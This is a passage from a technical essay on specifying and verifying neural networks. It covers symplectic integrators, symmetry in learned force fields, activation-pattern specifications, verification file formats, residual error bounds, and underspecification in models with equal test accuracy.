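Starting from *q* = 1 and *p* = 0 with *h* = 0.1, the first step gives *p* = −0.1 and *q* = 0.99, and the second gives −0.199 and 0.9701. The quantity *p*² + *q*² − *hpq* is 1 at the start and stays exactly 1, because the two update rules imply

$$p'^2+q'^2-hp'q'=p'^2+q'q=p'^2+hp'q+q^2=p'p+q^2=p^2+q^2-hpq.$$

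The true energy differs from half this quantity by *hpq*/2, so it stays within about 5% of its starting value however long the program runs.

The timing is less accurate. The program's weight swings too fast by a fraction of about *h*²/24, or 1 part in 2,400 here, so after 1,000 periods it is 0.42 of a period ahead. The real weight is then back at *q* = 1, but the program puts it at −0.90, near the opposite end of its swing.

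For one position *q* and one momentum *p*, a scheme is symplectic if each step preserves the area of any patch of starting states on a graph of *p* against *q*, though it may move and distort the patch. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner explain in a review why such schemes work well over long times, using the Verlet method, a standard choice for simulating molecules, as their example. The computed motion is nearly identical to the exact motion of a slightly different system, so the energy doesn't drift and the error in position grows only in proportion to time.

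The computed steps don't determine which system that is. *Non-unique Hamiltonians for Discrete Symplectic Dynamics* (2024) shows that infinitely many energy functions fit the same steps of a spring. One of them could take the weight through an extra full swing between steps.

### Preserving area and energy together

The table compares four schemes for the spring with *h* = 0.1. The implicit midpoint rule computes each change from the average of the old and new states. The last scheme leaves the weight where it is.

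| Scheme | Preserves area | Energy | Timing after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | no | nearly doubles every period | 3.3 periods behind |
| Symplectic Euler | yes | stays within about 5% | 0.42 ahead |
| Implicit midpoint | yes | exact | 0.83 behind |
| Do nothing | yes | exact | 1,000 behind |

The last two schemes have both properties, and both keep the weight on the correct path at the wrong speed. Ge and Marsden proved that this is the only way such a scheme can go wrong. Their theorem, which goes back to *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988), has four conditions:

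- The scheme uses a constant time step.
- It is symplectic.
- It conserves the energy exactly.
- The system conserves nothing else, apart from quantities that depend only on the energy.

The scheme then follows the exact solution up to a change of time.

For the spring, the proof can be drawn on the graph of *p* against *q*, where conserving energy keeps every state on its circle. One step maps a thin ring between two neighbouring circles onto itself and preserves area, so it can't stretch one part of the ring and squeeze another, and every point on a circle must turn by the same angle. The real weight's state also turns through equal angles in equal times, so one step of the scheme is the exact motion over some length of time. For larger systems, *Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) explains that a symplectic scheme is locally the exact motion for some energy function, which has to match the true energy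 if the scheme conserves the true energy and the system conserves nothing else.

Here the two partial specifications together leave only the speed free. A scheme that does nothing has speed zero and satisfies both, much as the constant function satisfied the lender's properties. Requiring each small step to be approximately right excludes this scheme.

The theorem is also a limit on what schemes can do. A scheme with both properties would compute the exact path of the system, and for most systems nobody knows how to do that. Tupper, in *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, turns this into a proof for systems with one position and one momentum. He considers any scheme that evaluates the energy function and its derivatives at finitely many points per step, and supposes that it preserves area and energy for every system:

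1. Apply the scheme to a free particle with speed 1. By the theorem, one step moves it the same distance *d* from any starting point.
2. Add a low hill to the energy function, far from the origin. Shape it so that it is zero at every point the scheme evaluates, both for a particle starting at the origin and for one starting at the foot of the hill.
3. Start at the origin. The scheme's calculation hasn't changed, so it moves the particle by *d*. By the theorem, this fixes how much exact motion one step represents for every particle with this energy.
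4. Start at the foot of the hill. The calculation hasn't changed here either, so the particle again moves by *d*. But a real particle slows down on the hill and covers less than *d*, which contradicts step 3.

So no such scheme can have both properties for all systems. It is not known whether one could exist for systems with some fixed larger number of positions, though Tupper rules it out under extra assumptions.

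Researchers have looked for ways around the theorem. At each step, *On the Existence of Energy-Preserving Symplectic Integrators Based upon Gauss Collocation Formulae* (2010) picks, from a family of symplectic schemes, the member that conserves energy from the current state. That member generally doesn't conserve energy from other states, so no single scheme has both properties. Other schemes vary the time step to conserve energy. According to *Adaptive Hamiltonian Variational Integrators and Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2017), one such scheme is symplectic only in a larger space that includes time and energy. Shibberu, in *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?*, argues that the theorem still applies there, because the scheme has a constant step in the larger space.

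### Sharing weights

A neural network can have a symmetry built in through its weights. Suppose four sensors stand around a circle, numbered 0 to 3, and a layer computes one output at each position. An ordinary linear layer has 16 weights:

$$y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j.$$

If the scene turns by one position, the outputs should turn with it. This determines most of the weights:

1. After the turn, sensor *j* reads what sensor *j* − 1 read before, counting around the circle.
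2. The output at *i* must therefore equal the old output at *i* − 1.
3. This has to hold for all readings, so the weights must satisfy $W_{ij}=W_{i-1,\,j-1}$.
4. Applying this repeatedly shows that a weight depends only on the difference *j* − *i*. The layer becomes $y_i=\sum_j w_{j-i}\,x_j$, with four weights instead of 16.

With weights (1, 2, 0, 0) and readings (5, 1, 0, 0), the outputs are (7, 1, 0, 10). Rotating the readings by one position, to (0, 5, 1, 0), also rotates the outputs by one position, to (10, 7, 1, 0).

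The same argument works for any finite group of transformations. If *g* and *h* are transformations and the signal has one value for each, the layer has to be

$$y(g)=\sum_h w(g^{-1}h)\,x(h).$$

Researchers call this a group convolution. Applying a ReLU to each output and stacking layers both preserve the symmetry. Summing the final outputs over the whole group makes the answer invariant. For images, the group can combine shifts with quarter turns, so the network applies the same small filter everywhere in four orientations.

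Building in a symmetry reduces the number of weights but doesn't determine their values, and even a network with all-zero weights is equivariant. If the task lacks the symmetry, building it in causes the excess invariance found in some robust digit classifiers. For example, a network that is invariant under all rotations can't tell a 6 from a 9.

### Forces between atoms

Simulations of molecules and materials need the force on every atom at every step. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks on the results. Such a network, called a learned force field or interatomic potential, is a surrogate model.

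Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms. Computing the energy from distances is the easiest way to guarantee both. For two atoms at distance *r*, a network might learn the energy (*r* − 1)². The force is minus the slope of the energy, so it acts along the line between the atoms and turns with them. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) notes that an invariant energy always gives forces that transform correctly, whatever the network does internally.

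Equivariant force models also use arrows inside the network. An atom can add up arrows pointing to its neighbours, each multiplied by a learned function of distance:

$$\mathbf v_i=\sum_j \varphi(r_{ij})\,\frac{\mathbf r_j-\mathbf r_i}{r_{ij}}.$$

If the molecule rotates, the distances stay the same and the arrows rotate. In water, the oxygen atom's arrows add up to one that points midway between the two hydrogen atoms. In carbon dioxide, the two oxygen atoms lie on opposite sides of the carbon atom, so the carbon atom's arrows cancel and their sum contains no information about the molecule's direction. Some models therefore also use higher-order features, which are sums of products of the arrows' components and don't cancel.

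Building in symmetry can greatly reduce the training data a network needs. *Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared nine force models on liquid water. The equivariant model NequIP gave accurate simulations after training on 1,000 structures. DeepPot-SE, whose features are only invariant, needed 90,000 to do equally well, but then ran more than 20 times faster.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured how errors shrink as data grows, using up to 34 million molecules. When the amount of data *D* limits accuracy, the error falls as 1/*D*^β. The last column follows from their exponents.

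| Model | How it treats rotation | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | learns it from data | 0.31 | 9.4 times as much |
| EGNN | arrows | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times |
| eSEN | higher-order features | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

These models differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC has no internal vector features but outperforms EGNN, probably because its messages involve more atoms. A comparison between versions of eSEN is cleaner. Raising the order of its features from 2 to 4 made its error fall faster as training computation increased.

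The size of the effect is puzzling, because rotations and shifts remove only six of the 90 coordinates of thirty atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say a theory explaining the gain is still needed.

### Any equivariant function

Building in a symmetry need not exclude any function that has it. Since ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, some network *N* is within ε of the intended equivariant function *F* throughout that range. For each rotation *R*, rotate the input, run *N*, and rotate the output back. Then average over all rotations:

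$$\bar N(x)=\operatorname{average}_R\ R^{-1}N(Rx).$$

The average is exactly equivariant and still within ε of *F*. Because *R*⁻¹*F*(*Rx*) = *F*(*x*), each term in the average differs from *F*(*x*) by at most ε. Averaged networks can therefore approximate every continuous equivariant function.

Particular architectures need their own proofs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite one for GemNet and a general result for message-passing networks with enough layers and unlimited width. A simple model that uses only the distances from each atom to its bonded neighbours, for example, can't tell a bent water molecule from a straightened one.

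An architecture with this universality can represent the right energy function and every wrong one with the same symmetry. The energies (*r* − 1)² and (*r* − 2)² are both invariant, but one gives a bond length of 1 and the other 2. The network has to learn which is right from the training data, just as physicists have to measure how a force depends on distance.

### Accurate, symmetric and unstable

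A network can learn this well from data for typical arrangements of atoms but badly for rare ones. Fu and colleagues ran water simulations of up to 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and counted a run as unstable once the spacing of the atoms was far from realistic. The table gives some of their results for models trained on 10,000 structures, with force error in meV/Å.

| Model | Energy-conserving | Force error | Stable time (ps) | Error in spacing of oxygen atoms |
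|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | yes | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 |
| GemNet-dT | no | 1.3 | 7 | 0.42 |
| NequIP | yes | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 |
| DeepPot-SE | yes | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 |
| SphereNet | yes | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 |

All five models respect rotations. GemNet-T had the smallest force error, but its simulations collapsed after an average of 25 picoseconds. Neither shorter time steps nor training on 90,000 structures helped. SphereNet never collapsed, but it got the structure of water wrong.

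In the collapses that Fu and colleagues examined, small local errors quickly led to extreme forces. A simulation takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and each step starts from the atoms' last positions, so one bad force can push them into arrangements unlike any in the training data. NequIP failed in the same way in one of six runs on a small peptide. That run started from an arrangement that was rare in its training data. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so current ones may be more stable.

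*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tests 64 pretrained models for such defects, using 14 checks that need no quantum calculations. Some of the checks concern symmetry. In one crystal, only mirror symmetry forces a certain shear stress to be zero, so a network with rotational but not reflection symmetry built in may predict a nonzero stress, which would slowly skew the simulated crystal. Other checks test whether forces match the slope of the energy, whether a simulation retraces its path when reversed, and whether heat spreads evenly over a molecule's vibrations.

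Models with similar reported accuracy differed by two orders of magnitude on these checks. In one case, fine-tuning improved a model's agreement with reference data but damaged its energy function enough that simulations failed.

Hänseroth and Dreßler check whether a model is consistent as an energy function, separately from whether it matches quantum calculations. Ordinary benchmarks mix the two questions. A textbook formula in which atoms repel at short range and attract at long range should pass nearly all of their checks, even if it made every bond 20% too long.

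### Learning the symmetry instead

Some developers do not build rotational symmetry into the architecture and instead train on randomly rotated copies of each structure. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies would be needed to teach each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 Å.

| Symmetry | Transformed copies per structure |
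|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a 10 Å periodic cell | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

Nearly all current models therefore build in symmetry under shifts and reordering, while rotational symmetry can be learned from large datasets. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues trained PET, a model with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, it scored 0.924 against 0.925 for eSEN, and it had a lower error in predicting crystal vibrations (0.119 against 0.170). A smaller PET tested on molecules had lower force errors than eSEN on five of seven subsets. PET needed more passes through the data than published equivariant models, and its Matbench scores come from averaging predictions over a grid of rotations, although this mattered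 for only one of the five metrics.

Small violations of symmetry can still matter. In one crystal form of titanium, every atom's surroundings are so symmetric that the forces on it must be zero. The form is unstable at low temperature, but a search for lower energy that starts there and uses an equivariant model never leaves it. PET's slight directional errors pushed the crystal into a different, locally stable form. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, since the starting form was unstable. But such errors can also mislead software that classifies crystals automatically. When they relaxed 256,963 structures, the software found the original symmetry in only 70% of the results at a tolerance of 0.01 Å, and in 88% at 0.1 Å.

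Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude the opposite, that symmetry matters more as models grow. They also tried replacing the symmetric architecture with a penalty for violating the symmetry. The penalty did not change how fast error fell as computation increased, and with it each training example took six times as much computation.

The two results don't directly conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained model is a plain message-passing network, whereas PET runs a transformer on each atom's surroundings. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because these became unstable when scaled up, and their models had to fit on one 40 GB graphics card. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues compare finished models with different training budgets, which doesn't show how fast each would improve with more data. Measuring PET's β the same way as eSEN's would help settle the question.

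### Dropping energy conservation

Some models also skip the energy function and predict forces directly, which makes them two to three times faster. Rotational symmetry doesn't make such forces conserve energy. Suppose the force on a particle in a plane always points anticlockwise, at right angles to the line from the centre. This rule is rotation-equivariant, but a particle moving anticlockwise around the centre gains energy on every lap. Requiring mirror symmetry would exclude this example but not every non-conservative force.

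Energy conservation is also harder to learn from examples, because a network can't learn it from transformed copies of a structure. Forces conserve energy only if a small change in one coordinate changes the force along a second exactly as much as the same change in the second changes the force along the first. For 30 atoms, 4,005 pairs of numbers must match (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues count 8,010 by including each pair twice).

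Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained two versions of PET on liquid water, one that predicts forces directly and one that conserves energy. The direct version's force error was about 30% higher. When it was used to simulate an isolated system, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond, which would add about 700 degrees in 100 picoseconds. With the general-purpose model ORB, water heated up ten times faster. Accurate time-stepping can't fix this, because symplectic schemes avoid drift by closely following some energy function, and these forces have none.

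A thermostat, a routine that corrects the atoms' speeds, can hold the temperature down but distorts the results in other ways. One kind kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 4.4 degrees too cold and the oxygen atoms 9.9 degrees too hot. Another controlled the temperature of both but made molecules move through the liquid about five times more slowly, which cancels the gain in speed.

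Researchers disagree less about energy conservation than about rotational symmetry. Fu and colleagues found that GemNet-dT, which predicts forces directly, worked well in simulations of a solid battery material with a thermostat. But Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, who defend learned rotational symmetry, still consider energy-conserving forces safer for crystal vibrations. They recommend direct forces mainly for the first stage of training, before fine-tuning the model to conserve energy. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti ran simulations with direct forces, which are faster to compute, and corrected them with energy-conserving forces every eighth step. The results were practically the same as with energy-conserving forces throughout, and the runs took about 20% longer than with direct forces alone.

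## Which richer specifications come closer to the intended function?

A force model with every symmetry built in can still predict chemical bonds that are all 20% too long. Researchers have proposed specifications that rule out more wrong functions, ranging from patterns inside the trained network to equations that determine the right answer.

### Patterns of active neurons

A new handwritten digit almost never falls inside the certified region around an old one. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) measured this on MNIST. For one test image of a 1, even the closest training image differs by 0.53 at some pixel. The network classifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away, as an 8, so no certified region around the training image can reach the test image. In every class, even the two most similar images were much further apart than 0.05,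 the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues report that such regions cover 0% of test images.

One approach specifies a digit by the neurons it activates. For the digit 1, it runs all training images of that digit through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. With a threshold of 0.99, a neuron that is active on at least 99% of the images must be active, and one that is active on at most 1% must be inactive. The other neurons can be in either state. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1.

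The earlier two-neuron network shows why this can cover so much. It computes *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and outputs class A when *h*₁ − *h*₂ is positive. If *h*₁ is active and *h*₂ is inactive, the difference equals *h*₁, which is positive, so the network outputs class A. This one-line proof covers a quarter of the plane. It misses the point (1, 0.5), where the network also outputs class A but both neurons are active. Dropping the condition on *h*₂ would include that point, but it would also include (1, −0.1), where the network outputs class B, so the proof would fail.

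The threshold controls this trade-off on MNIST. A lower threshold constrains more neurons, so fewer images fit the pattern. The table shows the counts for the 10,000 test images, summed over all ten digits.

| Threshold | Images that fit their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

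At 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image with the pattern for 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives 84% for MNIST as a whole, but the share over all ten digits is 78%. At 1.00 the pattern covers 99% of the 1s, but the proof fails because the network classifies some images with the pattern as other digits.

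Results on CIFAR-10's colour photographs were weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven photographs for which the network was known not to be robust. They added a pattern to the specification and proved robustness for three at a radius of 0.12, each against only one wrong class.

They call the pattern, "to some extent", a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The objection is that the network then supplies the standard it is checked against. Labelled training images constrain the pattern, so the proof would fail for a network that confused most 1s with 7s. But the pattern also covers every other image that activates the same neurons, whatever it shows. For example, in the digit classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white, the grey bar that turns a 1 into a 7 disappears before it can affect any later neuron, so if the original image fits the verified pattern for 1, the 7 does too.

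Geng and colleagues report that a test image labelled 7 fits their verified pattern for 1. Their counts for the 0.99 pattern include no such image, so the example may come from a different network. They blame the label, because some images with different labels look alike to people. They may be right, but a person has to look at the image to decide.

A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), enlarges the patterns by freeing neurons one at a time for as long as the proof still succeeds. The paper illustrates this on a slice of the ACAS Xu inputs where the advisory is "weak left". Certified regions around three reference points covered 4.23% of that area. A pattern from the same three points covered 10.61%, and a pattern from the whole area covered 26.36%. The enlarged version covered 32.43%, which left about two thirds of the area without a proof.

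Verifying neural networks has been called a "chicken-egg problem", since verification needs a specification and people use machine learning because they can't write one. Learning the specification as well only helps if somebody can tell whether it is right.

### Comparing several networks

The simplest form of global robustness rules out every classifier that gives more than one answer. Boetius and Leue formalise a version with an extra answer, "not robust here". Two neighbouring inputs must get the same answer unless at least one of them is marked "not robust here". For example, the lender from the first section could approve couples who score 3 or more, refuse those below 1, and refer the rest to a loan officer. Changing each input by up to 0.5 moves the score by at most 2, so no approved couple has a refused neighbour. A lender who refers every couple also satisfies this property.

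A specification that compares a network with a second one can exclude far more functions. Alberti and colleagues specify that the first outputs of two networks must never differ by more than 0.125 when both receive the same five inputs between 0 and 1. An engineer might want this after compressing a large network into a small one. If the large network's error never exceeds 0.05, the small one's never exceeds 0.175. A constant function passes only if the large network is nearly constant. How tightly the engineer can bound the small network's error depends on how well they know the large network's errors.

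A second network can also define a concept that nobody can write as a formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a network *f* that turns camera images into steering commands and has to slow down whenever a stop sign appears. The solution is to train another network, *g*, to recognise stop signs, and to require for every image *x*:

$$g(x)=\text{yes}\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=\text{decelerate}.$$

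Suppose *g* detects 99% of the stop signs that cars encounter. A proof of this property would then guarantee that *f* slows down for at least 99% of them, but it would not cover the other 1%. If *f* and *g* both learned from photographs taken in good weather, both might miss a sign covered in snow, which is why the paper recommends training them on different data.

The network *g* probably also gives false alarms on many possible pixel combinations, classifying them as stop signs when no person would. A correct *f* need not slow down for those, so a counterexample may be due to a mistake by *g* rather than *f*. Excluding such images would take another network that recognises realistic photographs. A car that always slows down satisfies the property, so an engineer would also have to specify when it should keep going.

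### Languages for writing specifications

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verifiers, could not express most of these properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) lists its limitations. A specification could cover only a single run of one network, and it couldn't mention hidden neurons or load a dataset. Users also had to write out every input separately, so robustness for an image with 792 inputs took a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical statement fits on one.

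People worked around these limits by changing the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark whose property compares an aircraft taxiing controller's output with a linear formula of its inputs. The benchmark's proposers added a connection that copies the inputs into the output so that the specification could refer to both.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, criticise this kind of workaround because the file that the verifier checks is then not the file that runs in practice. Their new version of the format makes several changes:

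- A specification can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to hidden neurons.
- It can state that two declared networks are the same model, as monotonicity needs, or that they have the same structure with different weights, as after retraining. A verifier can then reuse bounds from one for the other.
- The author has to state the number type. Choosing "real" gives the verifier explicit permission to ignore rounding.
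- Every specification has an exact mathematical meaning. The developers formalised the definition in Agda, a program that checks proofs.

People writing specifications still have to negate the property they want to prove, because they write the condition for a counterexample. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let them state the property itself and translate it automatically. CAISAR, from Alberti and colleagues, can load networks and datasets by name and translates one specification for nine verification tools. Vehicle includes the dimensions of each input in its types, so it can catch mismatched dimensions before verification starts. It can also pass a verified property to Agda, where an engineer can use it in a proof about a whole system. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

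High-level languages also help with units. A lender's program might subtract $50,000 from each income and divide by $20,000 before running the network. A perturbation radius of 0.1 on the network's input then means $2,000, but readers can't tell that from the specification unless it includes the conversion. High-level languages don't supply the knowledge that goes into a specification, however. An engineer can now write the stop sign property in a few lines and still need a good stop sign detector.

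### A database index

For some networks, the correct outputs are already known. For example, a database stores records in order of a key, such as a customer number, and uses an index to find a key's position. A learned index is a network that predicts this position, and the database then searches nearby positions.

One competition benchmark includes two such networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe the specification as a list of pairs of intervals, where the network must map every key in the first interval of each pair to a position in the second. Suppose the keys 10, 20, 40 and 80 are at positions 1 to 4. A key from 20 to 40 belongs at position 2 or 3 or between them. If the network returns a value between 1 and 4 for every key in that range, it is at most two positions off, so the database can find the key by searching two positions on each side.

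If the intervals cover the whole range of keys, this is a full specification with a tolerance, and the search then removes the remaining error. Constant functions fail it because, with a million keys and an allowed error of 100 positions, a constant prediction is close enough for only about 200 keys. Running the network on every stored key would give much of the same assurance, but the proof also covers keys that aren't stored, which the database has to report as missing.

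The benchmark simplifies the original design, in which one network selects which of several others makes the final prediction. Verifiers could not easily handle that selection, so the proposers trained a single larger network. A proof about the single network doesn't apply to the original design.

### Power flow

Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. This is the optimal power flow problem. Solving it takes time, so researchers train networks to predict the solution from the demand. The benchmark ml4acopf checks such predictions against four kinds of physical constraint:

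- The power flowing into each point of the grid equals the power flowing out.
- No transmission line carries more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Each voltage stays within its range.

The verifier has to show that, for all demands close to a given one, no constraint is violated by more than a tolerance. The equations involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support, so the proposers built the violation calculation into the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 supports the same arithmetic, so they would still have to do this.

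None of the four constraints concerns cost. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and two generators can each supply up to 80, one at $20 per megawatt-hour and the other at $50. The cheapest plan runs the first at 80 and the second at 20, for $2,600 an hour. The reverse plan costs $4,400, or 69% more, but it also satisfies every constraint, so a network that always output it would pass the verifier's checks.

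In this small example, an engineer could also check that a plan's cost is close to the minimum without knowing the best plan. Buying all the power from the expensive generator would cost $5,000. The cheap generator saves $30 per megawatt and can supply at most 80 megawatts, so no plan can cost less than $5,000 − $2,400 = $2,600. A verifier could then require the predicted plan to cost at most 1% more than $2,600. Tight lower bounds are harder to obtain for a real grid. The equations for alternating current aren't convex, so the bound an engineer can compute may lie below the cost of the best plan.

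### From a residual to an error

A physical law can leave a network even more freedom. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham et al., 2019) extended verification to quadratic properties, partly to check a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum with friction. The network takes the pendulum's position and speed and returns them one time step later. For every state, the energy after the step must not exceed the energy before it. This condition is necessary, but a network that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it, while wrongly predicting that the pendulum's position and speed never change.

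If we know the full equation of motion, we can check that instead. The amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy an equation is called the residual. The heated rod shows how to turn a residual into a bound on the error. Suppose the heater is uniform, with *q* = 8, and both ends are at temperature 0. The temperature *u* satisfies

$$u''(x)+8=0.$$

The exact solution is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which reaches 1 in the middle, but suppose we don't know this. A network proposes temperatures *v*(*x*) that are 0 at both ends. The residual is *r*(*x*) = *v″*(*x*) + 8. If it is never larger than *R* in size, then *v* is within *R*/8 of the true temperature everywhere:

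1. The error *e* = *v* − *u* is 0 at both ends, and *e″* = *r*.
2. The parabola *w* = *Rx*(1 − *x*)/2 is also 0 at both ends, and *w″* = −*R*.
3. So (*w* − *e*)″ = −*R* − *r*, which is never positive. A curve that starts and ends at 0 and never bends upwards can't go below 0, so *e* is at most *w*.
4. The same argument for −*e* shows that −*e* is at most *w*. The parabola's highest value is *R*/8.

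The factor 1/8 is the stability constant, which depends on the equation and not on the network. The table applies the bound to three proposals.

| Proposed temperature | Largest residual | Guaranteed error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.01 sin(π*x*) | 0.099 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 0 everywhere | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.001 sin(50π*x*) | 24.7 | 3.1 | 0.001 |

The constant function, which satisfied most of the properties in earlier sections, gets a guaranteed error as large as the highest temperature on the rod. The third proposal is almost exactly right but has a large residual because it wiggles rapidly, so a large residual doesn't prove that a solution is bad, although a small one proves that it is good.

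A small residual is sufficient for being close to the intended function, whereas robustness, monotonicity and symmetry are only necessary conditions. Every proposal for the rod with a residual below 0.08 is within 0.01 of the true temperature, and a lower limit guarantees a smaller error. This guarantee holds because the rod's equation has exactly one solution. In the previous example, a verifier also checks that a plan nearly satisfies an equation, the power balance, but that equation has many solutions, so the plan may still be far from the cheapest one.

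An engineer can compute the residual without the true solution or a solver, and it gives a valid bound on the error even for a heater pattern unlike anything in the training data.

However, the residual has to be small at every point, and checking a sample of points can be misleading. Suppose the heater is off, so the true temperature is 0 everywhere. A ReLU network could propose

$$v(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,\,x-0.5),$$

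which rises in a straight line to 0.5 in the middle of the rod and falls back to 0. Its second derivative is 0 at every point except the middle, where it doesn't exist. A sample that misses the middle would show a residual of exactly 0, although the error is 0.5. The proof above needs *v″* to exist everywhere, so an engineer should use smooth neurons and a verifier that can bound the network's derivatives over whole intervals.

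### When the stability constant is too large

Suppose the rod also contains a chemical that releases heat in proportion to the temperature, so that the equation becomes *u″* + λ*u* + *q* = 0. The stability constant rises from 0.125 at λ = 0 to 1.46 at λ = 9, 18 at λ = 9.8 and about 130 at λ = 9.86. At λ = π², or about 9.87, no stability constant exists, because adding any multiple of sin(π*x*) to one solution gives another. The equation then no longer determines the temperature, so a residual of 0 is compatible with an error of any size.

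Time can have the same effect. Consider two equations that both start from *u* = 1:

$$u'=1-u\qquad\text{and}\qquad u'=u-1.$$

The equations *u*′ = 1 − *u* and *u*′ = *u* − 1, with *u*(0) = 1, both have the solution *u* = 1 at all times. Disturbances shrink over time in the first equation and grow in the second. Suppose a network's approximate solution starts at 1 and has a residual of at most 0.001. For the first equation, its error never exceeds 0.001. For the second, the error after time *T* can be as large as 0.001(*e*ᵀ − 1), which is 22 at *T* = 10 and about 485,000 at *T* = 20. Making the residual a thousand times smaller would delay this growth by only about 7 units of time.

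Weather is like the second equation, so a small residual can guarantee a good forecast for a few hours, but not for a month. For many nonlinear equations, the constant also depends on the unknown solution, and the best available estimate of it may be too large to be useful. Engineers then have to go back to comparing the network with a solver, one input at a time.

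## Do properties and test accuracy together justify trust in an opaque model?

Most networks have no equation to check them against, so the usual evidence is accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy rules out the constant function, which satisfied nearly every property of the lender's network. It also limits how often two models can disagree. When two classifiers give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong, so two models that are each 99% accurate disagree on at most 2% of inputs.

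The 2% limit holds only for inputs that resemble the test data. If some kinds of input are up to ten times as common in use as in the test data, the limit rises to 20%. For a kind of input that never occurs in the test data, test accuracy sets no limit.

### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with similar test accuracy. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They tested the fifty networks on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

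| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast strongly changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Brightness strongly changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Assuming a roughly normal spread, the best of the fifty networks probably classified about 25% of pixelated images correctly and the worst about 14%. The choice of test images can't explain this gap, since with 50,000 photographs it accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which networks would do better on pixelated ones.

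On average, a pair of the networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, well below the maximum of 48% that their error rates would allow. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51%.

In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had the models compare "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" with sentences such as "a doctor is walking". A model that ignores gender should give both comparisons the same score. Instead, the difference between the scores correlated with the share of women in each profession, at about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. The strength of this correlation had little relation to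 a model's accuracy.

Equations with unknown constants can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two constants, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the data determine only this difference. Suppose infections grow by 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 1.2 with *D* = 1 fit. But the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

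$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is 30% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would show which pair is right.

### Using a property to choose

A property can serve as that extra measurement. An engineer can train many equally accurate models and keep those that satisfy the property, or build the property into training.

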